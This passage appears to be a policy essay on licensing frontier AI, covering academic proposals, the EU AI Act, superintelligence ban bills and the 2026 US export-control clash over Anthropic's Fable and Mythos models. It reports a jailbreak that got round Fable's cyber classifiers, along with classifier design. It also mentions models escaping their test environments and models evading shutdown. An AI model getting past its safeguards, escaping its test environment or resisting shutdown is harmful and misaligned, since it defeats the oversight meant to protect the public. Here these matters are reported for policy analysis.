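*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early argument for special rules. Its authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that such rules were needed because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies of a model can spread quickly. It suggested requiring a licence for wide deployment, as governments do for drugs. To get one, a developer would have to meet safety standards, such as testing for dangerous capabilities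 and letting outside experts examine the model. Depending on the results, the developer might release the model freely, add safeguards or hold it back.

They thought a second licence, for development, might also be necessary, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens in the United States must register and accept inspections. This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which models that companies were using internally escaped their test environments.

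In 2023 the same authors considered licensing excessive for the models then on sale, which did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. Cato now describes biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks from frontier models as "very much real", so their condition for licensing is much closer to being met.

Altman's position has moved back and forth. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By September 2026 he was again at odds with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more government oversight, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report.

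### The comparison with drugs

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. Carpenter and Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly in several ways.

The first problem is defining the product. A pill has a fixed formula, but a model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. The second is that nobody knows the possible harms well enough to estimate their probabilities, while a drug trial measures known outcomes in a known group of patients. The third is that harm can spread beyond the user. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but a computer virus written with a model can hurt people who have never used the model.

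In one respect, drug approval is closer to per-use licensing than the AI proposals are. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, and a company must apply again to market it for another. Doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions. Neither Altman nor Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring developers to state a model's purposes and apply again for new ones.

### Rules for developers

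A model licence needs a test for which models are powerful enough to require one. In 2023 the usual test was the amount of computing power used in training. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators liked it because they could track the resources a company was buying, roughly predict the resulting model's abilities, and leave small companies and users alone. But the method depends on pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. By early 2025, evidence was growing that developers were getting less of their progress from larger pretraining runs. A licence required only above a certain training size could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

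*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The rules would still apply to a company whose most dangerous model had a small training run or was never released. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper.

A law could license developers, as Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote, but recent proposals mostly impose duties on developers without requiring a licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for bigger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists no requirement in the bill that developers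 get permission.

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that officials in the executive branch are considering a body for AI similar to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Its rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, and a company could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. If companies had to belong to it to do business, membership would work much like a developer's licence.

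These proposals are even further from use-by-use authorization than model licences are. Under them, a developer in good standing could sell its model to a hospital, a bank and a chemist without any authority reviewing any of the three uses.

### Licences for high-risk uses

Law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) made the proposal closest to use-by-use authorization. In *From Transparency to Justification*, they argued for presuming high-risk AI unlawful until its developer had shown that it was fair, accurate and non-discriminatory. They conceded that this might look impossible to administer when firms of all sizes were already using AI, so they suggested starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices and extending the rule to smaller firms gradually, if at all.

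*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed turning the presumption into a licence. An agency would require proof, before deployment, that a system was secure, accurate, suitable for its task and open to correction. The paper argued that existing rules mostly responded after AI had harmed people, who often had little or no way to seek redress.

Like Title III, this proposal forbids by default and makes the applicant justify an exception, but each approval would cover more. If the agency licensed software that ranks job applicants, an employer could use it on a million people without asking again, while a wiretap order covers one investigation for 30 days.

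The EU's AI Act took a milder route. It has a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, among them education, hiring, access to loans and benefits, policing, migration and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- assess and reduce its risks, and check the quality of its training data;
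- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it;
- complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements;
- for most of the listed uses, register the system in an EU database.

For most uses on the list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body has to do it for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check. So the bank's supplier would complete its own assessment and then start selling. The list is also the opposite of a positive list, because the Act regulates the uses on it and leaves most others alone.

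The Act also lets providers take a system off the list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and documents the reasons. Bertolini, a legal scholar, compares classifying a system under these rules to answering the riddle of the Sphinx. No one else checks the provider's decision unless a regulator later reviews the file.

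The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require case-by-case approval for only one use, police searches of recorded footage for a particular suspect's face. Police must request permission from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours at the latest, but they need none for the first identification of a suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. Article 5 also requires approval for each live search, so the Act's use-by-use approvals all concern police facial recognition.

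The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the start to December 2027. So even this law, which mostly lets companies check their own compliance, has not yet been tested on the uses it lists.

| Proposal or law | What needs permission | Who decides | What one decision covers |
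|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Any effort above a set level of capability | A new federal agency | Every use |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | General-purpose and high-risk models | An independent oversight body | Every use of the model |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Wide deployment, perhaps development | A regulator | Every use of the model |
| Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023 | A high-risk AI system | A licensing agency | Every use of that system for its purpose |
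| AI Act, most high-risk uses | Nothing | The provider checks itself | Every sale of the system |
| AI Act, face search of recorded footage | A search for one suspect | A court or independent authority | That search |

### Calls for a ban

Some people think governments should ban the most advanced AI rather than license it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) urged governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

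In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The proposal was therefore a moratorium, but the statement did not specify who would decide when those conditions had been met.

Lawmakers began to take up the idea in 2026. In March, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres. According to Gizmodo, the halt would last until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions, including government approval of AI systems before release. The bill would use a ban to force a vote on authorization, much as Friedman wants courts to do with police surveillance.

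In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize its five provisions:

1. A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.
2. A pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models.
3. The agency itself, which would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading a shutdown command.
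4. Penalties for breaking the ban or the pause: up to 20 years in prison for a person, and dissolution for a company.
5. A policy of using international agreements and export controls to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence.

Fortune also reports that, after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The proposal would combine a ban on one category with required approval for the rest, as Article 5 does for facial recognition.

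The bill's summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Most people use the word for AI well beyond human ability. Under the bill's wording, a developer and the agency could disagree about whether a model already on the market qualifies, and the answer would determine whether releasing it was legal or punishable by prison.

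The summary also forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but does not specify whether this includes the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Similar wording in the wiretapping ban of 1934 let government lawyers argue that the ban did not bind federal agents. A president who believed a rival country was close to superintelligence would have a stronger version of Roosevelt's argument for an exception.

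Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump would still have to sign the bill.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on September 8 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government does not consider the bill the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

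The campaign has continued in Parliament and the press. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for limits on superintelligence in an October debate. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti urged governments to act before "another warning shot". Miotti runs ControlAI, which published the letter to Burnham.

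### Blocking a release instead of licensing it

The plans with the best chance in Congress would not require a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report about talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

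A bipartisan House bill from July would apply at an even later stage, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

If the regulator is slow, a model that needs a licence is released late, whereas a model that the regulator can only block goes on sale in the meantime. This matters most for open-weight models, since no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Trump administration prefers to avoid even the appearance of licensing, and its June 2026 executive order on sharing models with federal evaluators specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licences, as Koonin notes.

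### Can the government enforce a licence?

In June 2023, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published a well-known early objection to licensing AI, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Supporters of licensing had compared AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments try to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that governments could not enforce such a limit on AI, because the knowledge is widespread and computing gets cheaper. They also argued that licensing would benefit established companies and make society less secure, because one flaw could affect most products if they ran on a few companies' models.

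This objection claims both that a licence would be unenforceable and that it would keep competitors out, but a licence that nobody can enforce can hardly exclude anyone. Both claims could still be partly true if the rules discouraged law-abiding newcomers and did little to stop people willing to break them. Supporters can also answer that a licence is useful even if some people evade it, because it would still reduce the number of people with the most dangerous models.

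The industry has since become concentrated without any licensing law. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. With so few large companies, a frontier licence would be easier to enforce than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but it could still make it harder for a fourth company to join them. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that risk. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated, and staff rotation at regulators.

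Their objection is stronger for models behind the frontier. A model that takes a giant company's resources to build today may take far less in a few years, and a licence for models would then have to cover many more developers.

### Should the law regulate tools or uses?

Howard (2023) responded to the licensing proposals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warning that they would concentrate power and do little for safety. In 2024, Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, compared model makers to the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors, who cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their products. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that making them liable for misuse would leave only big companies with large legal teams able to build such tools. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses such as healthcare, criminal justice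 and critical infrastructure.

This is the strongest published case for authorizing uses instead of models, and it works well for the hospital and the bank, which a regulator can find and which have reasons to obey. It works less well for a criminal who uses a model to attack a power station, because he will not apply for permission. It also doesn't cover harm that a model causes inside its developer's own offices, before any customer has a use to license.

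Howard's comparison with calculators has also weakened. A word processor does not carry out a cyberattack on request, and a developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. The comparison still fits open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers.

### Could a regulator do the job?

Neel Guha and colleagues raised more practical objections to licensing in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Licensing requires an agency and a set of criteria, which could take months or years to establish. The burden of licensing also falls hardest on small developers. A single agency for all AI would overlap with the agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. Terms like "dangerous capabilities" also have no obvious technical definition for a regulator to apply.

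They suggested that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government oversight, so that officials could learn about the risks without hiring a large staff. The FRONTIER Act takes much the same approach. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that such rules never require a developer's precautions to be adequate. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If that is right, a company could weaken its safety policy and still pass an audit of whether it followed that policy.

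The alternatives to licensing also face the capacity problem. Officials who can block an unsafe model must be able to recognize one, and they may have less time to do it than a licensing agency would. Drawing on the industry's own experts, as FINRA does, would help with skills. Lawfare acknowledges the main worry, that the companies would control the body, but says careful governance design could prevent this.

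US courts would also limit how the government could license AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment may protect a model's code or output to some extent without ruling out licensing. An agency would need clear authority from Congress, and the law would have to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Otherwise, a company that lost its licence could argue that the government had taken the model without a fair procedure.

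## 2026: export licences and government review of frontier models

While Congress was still debating whether to license frontier AI, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after the company agreed to cooperate more closely with the government.

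Ten days before that letter, President Trump signed an order that invited developers to submit new models for review and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In August the White House finished the rules for those reviews but shared them only with participating companies.

### A model for approved customers

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help. The company thought it too dangerous to sell openly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms that control critical infrastructure, so that they could patch their own flaws before attackers found them. The program, called Project Glasswing, added about 40 more software companies after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

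Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Then the company told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when the government asked, but the Washington Post reported that the growing list had damaged officials' trust. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

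In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements letting the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been examining models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024.

### The order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign the order two weeks earlier but put it off because the industry feared overregulation. An outline of the earlier version gave the government 90 days with each new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) (Executive Order 14409), cut this to 30 days.

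1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as one.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that. The law firm Skadden also expects a narrow release to partners before a broad one (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

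The order adds that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, a White House adviser, had secured that clause because he feared that licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. Just Security, a site on national security law, argued that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to impose a permit scheme anyway. The clause applies only to that section, so the Commerce Department could still use the powers it already had under export law.

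### Friday, June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

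Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of the next day. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

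### How a licence for exports reached users in America

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the buyer or the purpose. A company that needs a licence to sell a controlled chip to a foreign university, for example, applies to BIS, which decides on that sale. Ordinary export licensing is therefore close to use-by-use authorization.

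BIS can also require a company to get a licence for a kind of transaction that would otherwise need none, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, the requirement starts at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia over exports to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes them as fairly routine in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

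That included foreigners living in the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Chicago shows a Canadian engineer on its staff controlled designs for a chip-making machine, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Commerce applied the same reasoning to AI, so Anthropic would need a licence before Fable could answer a question from her.

The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time. So Americans lost access too, including security teams that had been using Mythos to repair their own software.

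The letter applied regardless of what anyone wanted the models for, so a hospital in Lyon needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licences for individual users, and BIS could have distinguished the hospital from the officer. But no company could file an application for each of the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable to.

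### Was it an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person everywhere.

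The bigger legal difficulty is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote access to software as outside export law if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone using Fable never sees its weights or source code. The deemed-export rule even excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

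Commerce's best defence may rest on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, thought the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", and he has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the letter targeted the models and did not mention their answers.

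On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### What each side argued

The administration's main argument was that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from accessing Mythos, the more advanced model. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

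Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. They had told the company that Fable would be the first test of the June 2 order, and they thought Anthropic had not taken their request for a fix seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official said Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

Anthropic replied that it had received explicit government approval to release Fable and had never refused to fix anything. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and repair its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same flaws. All eight models it tested could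 write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. The company warned that recalling models over jailbreaks this narrow would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

If those tests are right, taking Fable offline denied attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it says researchers at CAISI also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the company also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials therefore had good reason to worry about relying on a filter to contain a dangerous model, but rather weak evidence that there was an emergency that Friday.

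Some people suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. Danny Jenkins, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something.

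### The terms of withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable stayed offline until July 1, when Anthropic restored it, a day after Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the terms *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

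Anthropic then published its own, more detailed list. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless coding requests as well, and users who trigger it get an answer from a less capable model.

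Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "approve" is surprising because the government had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier. Anthropic had also promised early access to future models, which the June 2 order had made voluntary for developers.

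### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The company showed officials the model's abilities and its launch plans, and they asked it to start with a limited release. On June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Chief executive Sam Altman told users this was "bad news" and said the process was not quite optimal in the company's view. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

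On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received no export letter, but it had seen what happened to its competitor two weeks earlier. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would otherwise have agreed.

### The framework nobody can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review process. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The next day White House staff met companies to go over the final version. The White House did not plan to release it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework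 under wraps* (2026).

Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

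The framework exempts open-weight models and is not supposed to restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the industry they were considering adding these models. Even if expanded, a voluntary framework could hardly cover the strongest open models from China. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

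It is sensible to keep part of such a framework secret, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass it and might teach attackers something. Those aren't reasons to hide who decides, how long a review can last or how a company can object. Tech Policy Press argues that the trigger for review, whether a public number or a classified test, should come with incident reports, authority to update the criteria, and a check for major changes after initial training.

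In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called on the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got. Conner noted in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that the White House still had not released the framework and that outsiders did not know whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

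### Voluntary review or a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that the United States now licenses frontier models. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that officials now set the standards a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. Developers also know from Anthropic's case what may happen if they decline to cooperate.

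Conner is most worried about favouritism. Without public rules, he writes, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Still, he thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

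The system remains voluntary on paper, as the order does not require developers to submit models or penalize them for refusing. Developers had volunteered their models for testing for two years before the export letter, so fear cannot be their only motive. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, wants to keep the system voluntary, with companies sharing their most advanced models a few weeks before release and the government gaining no new legal powers. It warns that whoever holds power next will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. Conner has a similar fear but draws the opposite conclusion about legislation.

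The best test of whether government review was voluntary would be a company that released its model against the government's wishes. Officials say Anthropic did roughly that, and it received the export letter within days. Anthropic says it had approval. If so, the case that review was voluntary is even weaker, because cooperating did not protect the company. On either account, a frontier developer in the summer of 2026 could not safely treat the government's request as optional. This conclusion is weaker for anyone releasing an open-weight model, since the framework does not cover them.

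The Cato Institute objects that developers must now worry about the next creative use of an old law. Martijn Rasser, of a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, thinks the country needs a "statutory, predictable process", according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic agrees on this point, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair law.

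### Permission from the developer

Developers also run their own permission systems. In November Anthropic replaced its two models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

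Anthropic's approval system is closer to use-by-use authorization than anything the government did in 2026. It restricts use by default, lets organizations in a short list of fields qualify, and requires Anthropic to review applicants. Anthropic is also better placed than any agency to notice misuse, because the model runs on computers it can monitor. But Anthropic sells the model, and a university laboratory that it turns down cannot appeal to a court. Approval also covers an organization rather than each task it undertakes.

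Fable's classifiers screen each request and block those that are clearly dangerous. They also block ambiguous ones, since a request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter still doesn't give access to anything seriously dangerous. As a result, some legitimate users are refused without a chance to explain their purpose, though they can rephrase the request or, if they qualify, apply for Mythos.

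After June, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on June 12, they would at least have known what they disagreed about.

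### Laws that require disclosure

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and none requires permission to release a model. The Paypers, a financial news site, compares them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar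 on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws do not let a state stop a release, so they would not have kept Fable off the market. They do provide public rules that apply equally to every large developer, which the federal process lacked. A state official who wanted to know how Anthropic handles jailbreaks could start with a published document.

The House bills described earlier differ in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure, as the state laws do, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers emergency shutdowns. Both had just been introduced when Conner wrote in August, and he called them early attempts. The kill switch bill addresses the June episode more directly, because it would replace an improvised use of export law with a power that Congress had debated.

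In October China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Washington, in its letter of June 12, had treated such access as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. It is a published list for all exporters, whereas the American rule named two models from one company in a confidential letter.

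### Measured against an authorization law

The town with the thermal cameras needed a law with six parts. The table sets the two federal measures of 2026 against them.

| Part of the law | Export letter, June 12 | Review framework, August |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Developers of closed models who volunteer |
| Positive list | None; all use by foreign nationals needed a licence | None published |
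| Gatekeeper | The Commerce Department | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director decides which models count |
| Conditions | Anthropic's promises on safeguards, protocols and reporting | Up to 30 days' early access under security terms |
| Records and public reports | None published; Bloomberg printed a copy of the letter | Logs of who uses the models; none published |
| Penalty for breach | Criminal and civil penalties | None known, but officials can turn to export controls |

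Both had a gatekeeper, and the letter carried serious penalties, but neither listed permitted purposes. When the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, it did so for all users at once, whatever their purpose. Purpose mattered only for the early partners, whom Anthropic chose because they would use Mythos to defend their own systems.

The export letter rested on a statute, so it had a firmer legal basis than Attorney General Mitchell's approvals of wiretaps in 1931. But Congress had never voted on whether answering a question typed into an AI model is an export. Commerce decided that alone, much as the Justice Department once decided what "divulge" meant. Commerce's interpretation gave it power over a private company, whereas the Justice Department's interpretation had excused its own agents.

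The missing records matter most for judging whether the government was right. Even a short public account of the Amazon report from officials would have let independent researchers test Anthropic's claim that weaker models do the same. CAISI, which had shared its findings on models with the public, was the unit best placed to publish one, but Gizmodo reported that June that a White House directive had severely weakened it.

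Secrecy and speed were defensible on the first evening if officials believed that attackers could use Fable immediately. Title III also allows emergency wiretaps, but it requires officials to apply to a judge within 48 hours. Nothing required Commerce to justify its letter to anyone outside the executive branch during the 18 days it was in force, and the only court challenge came from a customer.

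## 2026: the dispute over military uses of Claude

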